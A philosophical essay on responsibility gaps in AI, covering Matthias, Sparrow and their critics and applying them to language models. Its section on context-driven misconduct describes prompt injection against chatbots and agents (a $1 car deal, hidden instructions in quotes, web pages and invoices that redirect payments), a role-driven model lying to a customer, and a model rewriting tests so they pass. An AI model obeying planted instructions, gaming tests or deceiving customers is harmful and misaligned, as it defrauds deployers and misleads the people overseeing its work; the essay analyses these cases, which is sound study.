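# Responsibility gaps: who is to blame when an AI system's misconduct is excused

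## What is a responsibility gap, and what does it mean to excuse a wrongdoer?

A responsibility gap is a harm that would deserve blame if a person had caused it, but for which no person or machine can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, arguing that machines that learn would act in ways their makers could neither predict nor control. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Critics have since denied that such gaps exist.

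The dispute now extends to language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, which sometimes do wrong only because of what somebody has put in front of them, such as a manipulative message or a document with a hidden command. We might excuse the model in such cases, much as we might excuse a clerk whom a forger deceived. That would take blame off the model but leave open who else is to blame, if anyone. To judge whether this leaves a responsibility gap, we need a fairly exact idea of what blame requires and what defeats it. Moral and legal philosophers had worked out most of that with only human beings in mind.

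### Control and knowledge

Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong because of what one intended, knew or carelessly ignored. Philosophers usually set two conditions for it. The control condition requires that the agent had enough control over what happened, and the knowledge condition requires that the agent was sufficiently aware of it. Lacey (2015) traces the pair back at least to Aristotle in *Responsibility without consciousness*. R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, illustrates both conditions in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) with a visitor who knocks over a Ming vase. The visitor is not to blame if a running child barged into them, because they lacked control. The visitor is also not to blame if somebody had just put the vase behind a door that the visitor then opened, because they lacked knowledge.

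The knowledge condition is harder to pin down than the vase example suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a wall button and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. For John to deserve blame, it seems he must have known what the button would do, that pressing it was wrong (or at least had the features that made it wrong), that harm might follow and, on some accounts, that he had an alternative. Philosophers disagree about how specific his foresight has to be. Some think he must have believed that Mary might break an arm, while others think it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt. This disagreement matters for deciding whether to blame a company that knows its model will sometimes misbehave but does not know how.

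Ignorance can also be a person's own fault. If John mistook the button for a light switch because he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or had ignored the warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say his ignorance does not excuse him. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food also seems blameworthy, even though she did not think of the danger at the time. This is why the definition includes the words "carelessly ignored". Some philosophers are stricter and hold that people are blameworthy only if their wrongdoing traces back to a moment when they consciously did wrong. On this view, far fewer people deserve blame, whether or not a machine was involved.

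### Justification, excuse and exemption

A person who admits doing something harmful can still avert blame by offering a justification, which is a reason why the act was right in the circumstances. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, gives the example of someone who hits a man to stop him from strangling her. An excuse concedes that the act was wrong but gives a reason not to blame a normally responsible agent for it. Duress is a standard excuse, as when a man wounds a stranger because a third person has credibly threatened to kill his family unless he does. An exemption applies when the agent is not of a kind that anyone can fairly blame at all, such as a two-year-old who hits her brother with a toy.

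Excuses and exemptions are easy to confuse, since in both cases nobody blames the person who did the deed. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, distinguished them by how they change the injured party's view. An excuse, such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed", gives her reason to see the injury differently. She drops her resentment over that act but still treats the man as someone she can resent, thank or argue with. An exemption, such as "He's only a child", gives her reason to see the agent differently, as someone to train or manage. Strawson grouped this plea with others that he discussed only briefly, such as "He wasn't himself" or the plea that someone acted under post-hypnotic suggestion. In those cases, an abnormal state temporarily exempts someone who is ordinarily a fit object of blame. Whether these distinctions apply to a language model is disputed.

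The difference matters to defendants. As Gardner points out, a woman who has killed her violent partner might plead self-defence, provocation, or mental illness caused by the abuse. Pleading illness may be the quickest way to avoid conviction, but she may still prefer to plead provocation because it presents her reaction as reasonable, a claim she would give up by pleading illness. For that reason Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks that criminal law textbooks are wrong to list infancy and insanity among the excuses. To offer an excuse is to account for oneself as a rational being, which a baby cannot do.

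### Causing, answering, deserving blame, being liable

The word "responsible" can mean several things besides "culpable", and arguments about AI often shift between these meanings. In the weakest sense, being responsible for something just means causing it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, imagines a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of toxin, killing several colleagues. She caused the deaths, and if she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would also deserve blame for them.

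Answerability lies between the two. A person is answerable for something when others may properly ask him to explain and justify it, whether or not he deserves blame. Duff's example is a driver who tells his neighbour that he has run into her parked car. She should not blame him yet, because he may have swerved to miss a small boy, or his well-maintained steering may have failed. But she may demand an explanation, and she could fairly criticise him for walking off with a shrug. On Duff's account, her demand carries a presumption that he is to blame, which a good enough explanation would defeat, but swerving to avoid a snail would not. Similarly, in a criminal trial, once the prosecution has proved that the defendant wounded somebody intentionally, it is up to him to bring evidence of duress or self-defence.

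Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without culpability. (Duff uses the word more widely, to include being open to moral blame.) The clearest cases are those of strict liability, where the law requires no proof of intent or carelessness. Under a British statute of 1964, a person who reasonably believed the substance in his pocket was baking powder was guilty of an offence if it was a prohibited drug. Duff considers that unjust. *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* explains that English law also makes parents liable to conviction when their child plays truant, even if they told the child to go to school and punished the child for staying away. So when a court orders a company to pay for what its AI system did, it has not necessarily found that anyone at the company deserves blame.

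### Four gaps and two lookalikes

If responsibility has several parts, more than one can be missing. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) identifies four gaps.

- A culpability gap opens when the people involved in a wrong all have legitimate excuses. Their example is an avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
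- In a moral accountability gap, people lose the ability to explain their own conduct to one another. A doctor relies on an opaque diagnostic system and cannot give her patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap concerns officials, who owe explanations to citizens. A state may buy software to allocate welfare benefits from a private contractor that cannot or will not disclose why it failed.
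- An active responsibility gap looks forward. The people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it, like engineers who attend only to the technical benefits.

Matthias and Sparrow were writing about culpability, so from here on "responsibility gap" means a gap in culpability. Culpability and the other three kinds of responsibility don't depend on each other. For example, a company might give a complete and honest account of a disaster for which nobody deserves blame, so there would be answerability without culpability.

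A situation can look like a culpability gap when nobody can identify the culprit, but in a real gap there is no culprit. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a walker who steps in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it deserves a reprimand, but the walker will never find out who it was.

The problem of many hands is harder to set aside. It is the difficulty of blaming any individual when many people each contributed a little to a harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge and nearly 200 people died. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. The handbook chapter denies that there was any gap, because several people were to blame and the difficulty was working out how much blame each deserved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, by contrast, treat many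 hands as an old source of culpability gaps, which arose in bureaucracies and corporations without machine learning.

Each view seems right about some cases. If twenty people were each slightly careless, each of them is slightly to blame. If all twenty took reasonable care and the harm came from the way their work combined, nobody may be to blame. Which case applies to a particular AI system depends on what its makers and users did.

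### Context-driven misconduct

Context-driven misconduct is wrongful behaviour that a model shows because of its instructions, inputs, assigned role or situation, and does not show in ordinary use.

In the simplest case, the user manipulates the model. In December 2023 Chris Bakke got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a $76,000 car for $1, according to Jitterbit's *When Your AI Gets Tricked*.

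An attacker can plant an instruction in a document or web page that an AI agent reads while working, and the agent may treat it as if its user had given it. The trade publication SecurityWeek describes an agent asked to pick the cheapest of several supplier quotes, one of which had an instruction to the agent hidden in its metadata. The practice has spread to the open web. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports on a page that posed as a programming library's documentation and contained hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, with the money going to the attacker.

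An assigned role can have a similar effect without any trickery. Suppose a company tells its model to play a ruthless negotiator, and the model lies to a customer because a ruthless negotiator would. The pressure may also come from a task that rewards cheating. For example, a programmer tells a model to make a set of tests pass and checks only whether they pass, so the model rewrites the tests.

The prompter is whoever wrote the text that led to the misconduct. Manipulators and people who hide commands in documents want the model to misbehave, but the programmer who gave it a badly designed task wanted working software.

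What counts as "ordinary use" is debatable. A system that regularly handles strangers' documents will eventually receive a hostile one, and its owner could not reasonably call that extraordinary.

### The invoice

We can test the arguments on an invented case. Firm A, the developer, trains a model. Firm B, the deployer, uses it to read and pay suppliers' invoices, and for months it does so correctly. Then C, an outsider to both firms, plants an instruction in one supplier's invoice. The model follows the instruction and sends the payment to a fraudster's account. B has lost the money, and the supplier has not been paid.

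Criminals are already attempting attacks of this general kind. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the company Sublime Security observed a campaign of fake invoices for about $88,000 each, with hidden text for any AI agent that might be reading the recipient's email. This is not evidence that any agent has paid.

The human version is more familiar. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) describes an Australian construction firm that paid AU$900,000 to criminals in 2024. The invoice came from a supplier's real email address, but the supplier's system had been compromised and the invoice gave false account details. The firm's bank later recovered most of the money. If the accounts staff took reasonable care, they have the excuse of ignorance. The invented case is slightly different because the model followed an order from someone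 with no authority to give one, and a clerk who did that would be harder to excuse.

If the model does have an excuse, it is hard to say who is to blame. A did not write the instruction and may never have come across the trick. B relied on a product it did not build. C is the obvious candidate, but C's guilt would not by itself clear A or B. There is also no C when the misconduct comes from a role or task that somebody set in good faith.

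## Why did Matthias and Sparrow think nobody would be responsible?

Matthias and Sparrow both go through the people who might be to blame for what a machine did and find a reason to clear each of them. Later writers often cite them together, but the two give different reasons and disagree about what to do next.

### Matthias on control

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts with ordinary machines. A machine comes with an operating manual that describes what it will do and how to use it. On his account, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, and responsibility goes with control. If the machine causes harm, the operator is responsible when it behaved as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it didn't. The manual doesn't have to be written down. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns down his house while using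 one properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a NASA technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. The technician had too little control to be responsible, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance, as it does with other accidents. Matthias worries that machines that learn will make such cases much more common.

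1. We can justly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
2. An operator has enough control only if the manufacturer can specify in advance what the machine will do.
3. A manufacturer has enough control only if it can predict or prevent what the machine will do.
4. A machine that changes its own rules in use will sometimes do things that nobody could specify, predict or prevent.
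5. So neither the operator nor the manufacturer is responsible for those things.

Matthias uses "control" to mean both knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose, so his first premise combines the control condition and the knowledge condition. This premise is plausible for culpability. But he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and he concludes that manufacturers cannot be liable either. That conclusion doesn't follow, because strict liability can make a firm pay for harm that it took every care to avoid.

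Matthias attributes the errors to the machine itself, but he considers only human responsibility and does not ask whether a machine could deserve blame. To show that there is a gap, he also needs a premise that rules out blaming the machine, which Sparrow supplies.

### Matthias's four machines

The first example is a more advanced Mars vehicle. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. It too falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused this. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle was acting on facts it had gathered after landing.

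The second is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait.

The third is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use where there is no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms, and it diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer. Matthias thinks the programmer did the best anyone could. Having an expert check each result would defeat the program's purpose.

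The last example is a robot pet, an imagined successor to Sony's AIBO. It learns that galloping saves battery power, and while galloping around a flat it runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible.

These examples don't all support him equally well. Without deserving blame, a careful human driver might misjudge strange ground on Mars and a careful pathologist might raise a false alarm, so those two cases look like ordinary accidents rather than responsibility gaps. The diagnosis case also doesn't depend on the system learning while in use, since the designers knew there would be false alarms and accepted them for a good reason.

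The lift and the pet are better examples. A lift attendant who ignored a passenger for half an hour would deserve blame, and so would an adult who charged around a flat and knocked a child over. But it is easy to suspect the pet's manufacturer of carelessness, since a firm that sells a toy that can teach itself to gallop should have thought about the danger to children.

Matthias would probably reply that errors are part of how such machines work. Many of them use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. If a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, the lifts should learn to wait there, and to stop doing so when the conference ends. They can only learn this by trying actions, some of which will fail. While an error in a conventional program is always the programmer's, Matthias says that errors in a system that learns by trial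 and error are a precondition for learning and "not merely a product flaw", and that the designer has to permit them.

Matthias is right that an error by such a system does not show that anybody did a bad job. But a designer can permit some errors without permitting all of them. The lift could experiment with where it waits and still have a fixed rule against making anyone wait more than five minutes. Matthias also says that statistics don't solve the problem, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that this one will. But a firm that knows the failure rate can decide whether the product is fit to sell.

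### Sparrow's aircraft

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an uncrewed aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft has correctly identified the situation. It even has reasons of a sort, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other enemy soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

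His argument has a moral premise about war that Matthias's lacks.

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if there is typically nobody whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers of an autonomous weapon are not responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible for choices that the officer's orders did not determine.
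4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly by appealing to respect. He argues that killing people when nobody is responsible for the decision treats them "like vermin". He adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, which is a demand for answerability. He also argues that if courts cannot identify who is responsible for war crimes, they cannot prosecute them, and wars will be fought with less restraint. He accepts that every war includes some accidental deaths for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that would make such deaths typical.

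Sparrow gives two reasons not to hold the weapon's programmers responsible. They may have warned buyers that it sometimes attacks the wrong targets, so those who use it anyway take on the responsibility. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The warning only moves responsibility to the user, so the case for a gap depends on the comparison with parents.

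**The commanding officer.** According to Sparrow, armed forces prefer to hold the officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders long-range fire knows that some shells may land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow grants that the same might apply to an autonomous weapon if it were merely unpredictable. But he thinks such a weapon really chooses its targets, so the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it. He admits that what this amounts to "must remain somewhat mysterious".

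Matthias thinks unpredictability is enough to clear the operator, whereas Sparrow thinks it may not be. Under the artillery standard, the owner of Matthias's lift might well be responsible for the missed meeting, because the owner accepted the risk by installing a lift that experiments.

Sparrow (2016) is more cautious. In *Robots and respect*, he calls the argument controversial and suspects that it relies on a demanding idea of autonomy. He adds that at least some of the "autonomous" weapons then in development seemed likely to have no agency at all. We should arguably think of those weapons as carrying out the intentions of whoever commands their use, in which case the officer is responsible.

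Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if it makes sense to imagine punishing it, because holding someone responsible implies that they could deserve punishment. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but he argues that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us. If it later turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had done it a serious wrong and owed it compensation. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. If they did, they would be moral persons, and sending them to war in place of humans would still put soldiers' lives at risk.

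The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the suffering condition. Sparrow concedes in a note that punishment may not require suffering if its purpose is to educate or rehabilitate. But his conclusion that the machine cannot be responsible might hold even without the condition. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about language models, arguing that moral responsibility requires the ability to take on commitments, which they lack.

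### Child soldiers

Sparrow holds that a machine could have enough autonomy to clear the officer but not enough to bear any blame itself. He acknowledges that this may seem odd, and answers with the example of child soldiers. They make life-and-death decisions but don't fully understand the moral significance of what they do, so it would be wrong to punish them, and they are exempt in the sense introduced earlier. Yet their commanders don't fully control them.

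Sparrow says the difficulty with sending a child assassin is that the child can make choices, not that the child is unpredictable. Sending the child may be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height. He concludes that there is a region between things that merely play a causal part in their users' actions and full moral agents. He can easily imagine robots entering this region, but finds it difficult to imagine them becoming full moral agents.

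The comparison makes such a region seem possible, but gives less support to the claim that the adult escapes blame. Most people would say that a commander who arms a ten-year-old is more to blame for the resulting deaths than one who arms an adult, because the child cannot bear the blame himself. If so, we might also think that an officer who hands the decision to kill to a machine is more to blame than one who hands it to an adult soldier.

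### Why they reach different conclusions

Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because deploying them would be unfair to somebody. If we punish nobody, we wrong the people the weapons kill, and if we punish the officer, we may punish him for something he could not control.

He did not expect armies to hold back voluntarily. Requiring a human to approve every strike would avoid the problem for a while, but battles are getting faster and enemies can jam radio links. An army whose weapons had to wait for approval would be at a disadvantage against one without that requirement. This forecast looks reasonable so far. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, describes proposals to extend autonomous targeting from air defence to ground operations and cities. The software would be trained rather than programmed, and nobody could reliably predict how it would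 behave in conditions unlike those it was trained on.

Matthias thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic. Tasks such as planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that people can check, and most citizens would not accept leaving them undone. People also cannot always supervise the machines, because the machines may have better information or work too fast. He therefore wants society to deal with the gap through its moral practices and laws, though he does not say how.

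Somebody could consistently accept both conclusions, and keep the adaptive lifts while banning the adaptive bombers. Matthias has no equivalent of Sparrow's first premise, and he accepts that nobody is responsible for the technician's lost vehicle.

### Careless and silent manufacturers

Neither Matthias nor Sparrow excuses a manufacturer that has behaved badly. In a footnote to the lift example, Matthias says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it did not properly advertise their dangers, although there may have been no safer kind to sell. Sparrow says it would be fair to blame the programmers if their negligence caused the bombing. So a gap can arise only if the manufacturer was both careful and open about the dangers.

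If the manufacturer warned the buyer about the danger, however, Sparrow holds that the buyer takes on the responsibility. Matthias's account of operating manuals suggests the same, since he says that operators accept responsibility by using a machine as its manufacturer specified. If the manual says that the lift will occasionally strand somebody, then that is part of its specified behavior.

Matthias could answer that a general warning does not tell the operator when the lift will strand someone, and so gives the operator no control over when that happens. That seems right about the particular occasion, but the operator still controls whether to install the lift and whether to put a telephone on the 34th floor.

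### Models that do not learn in use

Matthias's fourth premise was that the machine changes its own rules in use. Most language models do not do this in any obvious way. A model's responses depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights of a leading model are frozen once it is released, and that a user who praises an answer does not alter them. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) also describes deployed agents as largely static. The context, meaning the instructions, conversation and documents in front of the model, does vary.

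But two of Matthias's other reasons for thinking that programmers lose control do not require the machine to learn while in use. One is that neural networks are black boxes. Programmers can read a conventional program line by line, but they cannot read what a network has learned and can only test it on examples. The other is that as the programmer determines less of a machine's behaviour, its surroundings determine more, and nobody can predict their influence when there are many users and situations. Matthias says this is "particularly true" of machines that keep learning, which implies that it can be true of others.

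Both reasons apply to language models. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that features like these create a responsibility gap, including the role of chance in a model's answers and training that rewards matching the data rather than telling the truth.

There is even a mathematical sense in which a prompt does the work of retraining. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the kind of block from which language models are built. The first part of a block combines a word *x* with its context *C* and produces a list of numbers, *a(C, x)*, or *a(x)* if there is no context. The second part begins by multiplying that list by a table of weights, *W*. In the simplest version of their result, deleting the context and adding the following table to *W* leaves the block's output exactly the same:

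ΔW = W [a(C, x) − a(x)] a(x)ᵀ / ‖a(x)‖²

This is because multiplying ΔW by *a(x)* gives exactly the difference the context would have made. No computer carries out this change to the weights. The change is specific to the word and the context, so it leaves nothing behind when the context is gone.

This result alone is not enough to defend the fourth premise. We could also describe a pocket calculator as a machine whose rules change whenever somebody types a number, yet its manufacturer can predict exactly what it will do. The result does suggest that we should not rely much on the distinction between changing a machine's rules and changing its input. For control, it matters more whether anybody can predict what a given input will do, and with a language model often nobody can.

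Many agents also keep notes. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that writes down skills and revises them according to how well they worked, so its behaviour changes with experience even though its weights stay fixed. Matthias's Mars vehicle is much the same, since it adds pictures and estimates to a database.

Records of this kind can change an agent a good deal. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 109 tasks, such as repairing code and correcting database queries. Putting records of its earlier attempts into its context raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4% without changing its weights. Updating the weights as well raised it only to 51.6%. With the records alone, the model needed fewer lookups, but it frequently skipped inspections and checks that the new task called for. Matthias had this kind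 of error in mind, a bad habit that a machine picks up from its own experience.

*Decoupling Memory from Context* points out that people can read and edit notes written in ordinary language. Matthias was much less worried about older systems that stored their knowledge as explicit rules, because people could inspect and correct the rules. A firm that lets its agent keep such notes therefore has a means of control that the lift owner in Matthias's example lacked, as long as somebody reads them.

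Matthias's argument still applies to models with fixed weights, but it is weaker. He held that manufacturers were "in principle" unable to predict what a learning machine would do. The developer of a model with fixed weights and no memory can test the same model that its customers will use, and can try any prompt as often as it likes. (Transformer reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid if models kept learning after release.) But the developer can't try every possible prompt, because there are far too many. That is a practical limit, and it excuses only a developer that took reasonable care within it.

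Matthias thinks people need enough control to be responsible, but not complete control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that a responsibility gap arises because users, developers and deployers lack complete control over what AI agents do. But nobody has complete control over a dog or a car, and we still blame some owners and drivers.

If the model in the invoice case keeps no notes, nothing about it changed between the payments it made correctly and the one it sent to the fraudster. Firm A could not have listed C's exact words in a manual, but it could have known that invoices might contain instructions and warned Firm B. If it gave that warning, Sparrow's view of acknowledged limitations would put the risk on Firm B. If both firms took care and neither had any reason to expect such a trick, the case for clearing them is about as good as for clearing the maker of the lift.

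Neither Matthias nor Sparrow discusses an outsider who, like C, sets out to make a machine misbehave. But Sparrow says in a note that other people can share responsibility for what an autonomous agent does, for instance if they are responsible for the circumstances in which it acts. So C would still be to blame even if the model were as autonomous as Sparrow's aircraft.

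## Why do critics deny that such gaps exist?

Matthias and Sparrow argued by elimination that responsibility gaps exist. Their argument fails if they cleared anyone too quickly or if there was no blame to assign in the first place, and critics have raised both objections. Friedman (2024), in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides respondents into those who doubt that gaps exist, those who think they exist but are little cause for concern, and those who are concerned.

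Critics make at least seven arguments, against different premises and with different conclusions. Some are meant to show that somebody is culpable. Others show only that somebody is answerable or liable, which does not close the gap in culpability.

### Fault or accident

The simplest objection is that no blame is left unassigned. When a machine does harm, either somebody was at fault and deserves the blame, or everyone took due care and the harm was an accident for which nobody deserves blame. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that if no rational agent could have foreseen what a weapon did, the case is morally no different from any other unforeseeable equipment failure in war.

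This is only useful if we can tell fault from accident. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, borrow a standard from engineering that they call the tolerance level, which is how reliable a system ought to be, given what reliability costs, what the system is worth, and who suffers if it fails. A bridge might have to last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses after rain expected only once in 300 years, nobody may be responsible, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

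For some products, we cannot infer fault from a single failure. Simpson and Müller's example is the malaria drug Mefloquine. Suppose the drug is acceptable only if it causes hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. We cannot tell from one hallucinating patient whether it meets that standard, because we would need figures for everyone who took it. The same goes for one misdirected payment by Firm A's model. Simpson and Müller add that the seller may owe the patient compensation even if it was right to sell the drug, so the seller can be liable without being culpable.

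The standard of due care also depends on who bears the risk. In an example from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we should expect 40 deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, leaving 11 expected deaths (1 + 10). The second policy saves more lives, but it seems unfair to the million. A developer therefore cannot prove that it took due care merely by showing that its product reduced total harm.

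Simpson and Müller require autonomous weapons to expose non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technically feasible. They accept that if a weapon met both conditions and still killed one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, nobody would be blameworthy for the non-combatants' deaths. They call this a "blameworthiness gap".

So critics can use this argument to blame someone only when there was a fault. When there was none, they agree with Matthias that nobody is culpable, but they don't think this is unusual. They seem right about his lift, but this is less obvious for a machine that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers.

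### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) develop the same idea in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They say that the harm machines do is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) go further and argue that the concept of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define such a gap as a case where a machine did something for which blame is fitting, although no human can be blamed for it.

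1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame somebody.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame somebody.
4. So there cannot be a case where blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed.

The second premise is plausible. For example, I have no reason to rescue a sailor who drowned last year, even if I regret his death. But the argument works only against their definition. If a gap is instead defined as a harm that would deserve blame if a person had caused it, there is no contradiction, because blame need not be fitting when a machine causes that harm.

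Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also give two reasons why people think they see gaps. People move too quickly from "something wrong happened" to "somebody deserves blame", forgetting about excuses and exemptions, and they overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but we blame him for getting into it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks extend this reasoning, called tracing, from one agent to another. If you sabotage someone's car, you may be to blame for the crash even though someone else was driving.

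Some critics distinguish the operators of a system, who contribute directly to what it does, from its enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. In one of their examples, a machine injures a factory worker because the safety officers and managers failed to put crucial safety measures in place. The operators have an excuse, but the officers and managers don't. A self-driving car has no operators, but it still has enablers, and a crash may be due to their negligence. A firm that deliberately arranged for a machine to do its dirty work would also be to blame for that arrangement.

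Some critics want to replace the idea of a responsibility gap with that of a "control gap". A machine has a control gap if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. In practice, such a machine exposes people to an unacceptable risk. Enablers have a duty to close control gaps by making the machine a moral agent, giving humans meaningful control over it, adding safety barriers, or restricting where and how it works. In the invoice case, Firm B might require a person to approve any payment to a new account, or limit how much the model can pay in a day.

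This is useful advice for preventing harm, but it doesn't guarantee that someone will be to blame if harm occurs. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if a machine has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty and are in principle to blame. That inference is hasty, because a risk can be unacceptably high without anyone having had reason to know about it, which gives the enablers the excuse of ignorance. If "in principle" allows for such excuses, then the harm is still either someone's fault or an accident.

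Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, takes a somewhat milder position than the 2024 paper, which concluded that we would be better off without the concept of a responsibility gap. He still thinks the usual concept is defective, but would divide it into two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

### Does the machine act on its own?

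Robillard denies that a weapon could be, as Sparrow suggests, something between a mere tool and a full moral agent. If the weapon is a genuine agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. It may also have rights, so switching it off could be a serious wrong. Otherwise, it is a set of human decision procedures in the form of software. He says it makes no moral difference whether a computer or an office building full of workers carries out those procedures. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he describes such a weapon as a social institution in physical form. Blame then falls on the people who built and used it, to the extent that they knew or should have known what they were contributing to and could have done otherwise.

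But many creatures fall between these two cases. A dog acts on its desires but cannot respond to moral reasons well enough to deserve blame. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, calls such beings "merely minimal agents" and assumes that autonomous weapons will be among them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use a similar category. Robillard says that an autonomous weapon of this kind would be a "weird moral chimera", but dogs have the same combination of traits and are not weird.

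Simpson and Müller also accept that there are agents in between, and even that such agents can leave a responsibility gap. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed the toddler James Bulger. Simpson and Müller think that if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen this, nobody was fully responsible for his death.

Critics deny that child soldiers create a responsibility gap. When children in the Lord's Resistance Army killed people, its leader Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants were responsible. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who lacks the competence to use it, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver drive off alone. This is a good reply to Sparrow as long as handing over the task was negligent. But once a learner has passed a driving test, it is no longer negligent to lend them the car. If a machine has passed every reasonable test and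 then does something terrible, its owner may be no more negligent than someone who lent a car to a qualified driver, but we could blame the driver and we couldn't blame the machine.

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, allows that machines may become much more autonomous, but denies that this settles who is responsible for them. She separates two decisions that Matthias and Sparrow treat as one: to release machines that nobody can understand or control, and to accept that no human is responsible for what those machines do. A society could make the first decision without making the second.

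By responsibility she mainly means accountability, a relationship in which someone owes an explanation to others who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Customs, laws and professional codes create such relationships, so people can create them for AI too. She gives strict liability as an example of holding people responsible for what they could not control. She concedes that a gap could still arise, but says it would result from "human choices not technological complexity".

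This works for answerability and liability, which largely depend on rules that people make, but not for culpability. A law that makes a manufacturer pay for every accident can't make it deserve blame for an accident that nobody could have foreseen. When Johnson was writing, it was still uncertain whether developers would release machines they did not fully understand. They have since done so with language models, so only her second decision is still open.

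### Command and supervision

Other critics think Sparrow cleared the commanding officer too quickly. Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that a military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among people at different levels and limits how freely each can act. The creators of an autonomous weapon working within that hierarchy would share responsibility for it with its military and civilian superiors. Sven Nyholm has suggested treating humans and machines as collaborators, with the machine under human supervision and authority. Himmelreich points out that Nyholm says he does not offer a fully worked-out theory.

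Himmelreich provides more of one. He says that a commander controls an outcome if two things are true of some order that she could give:

- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
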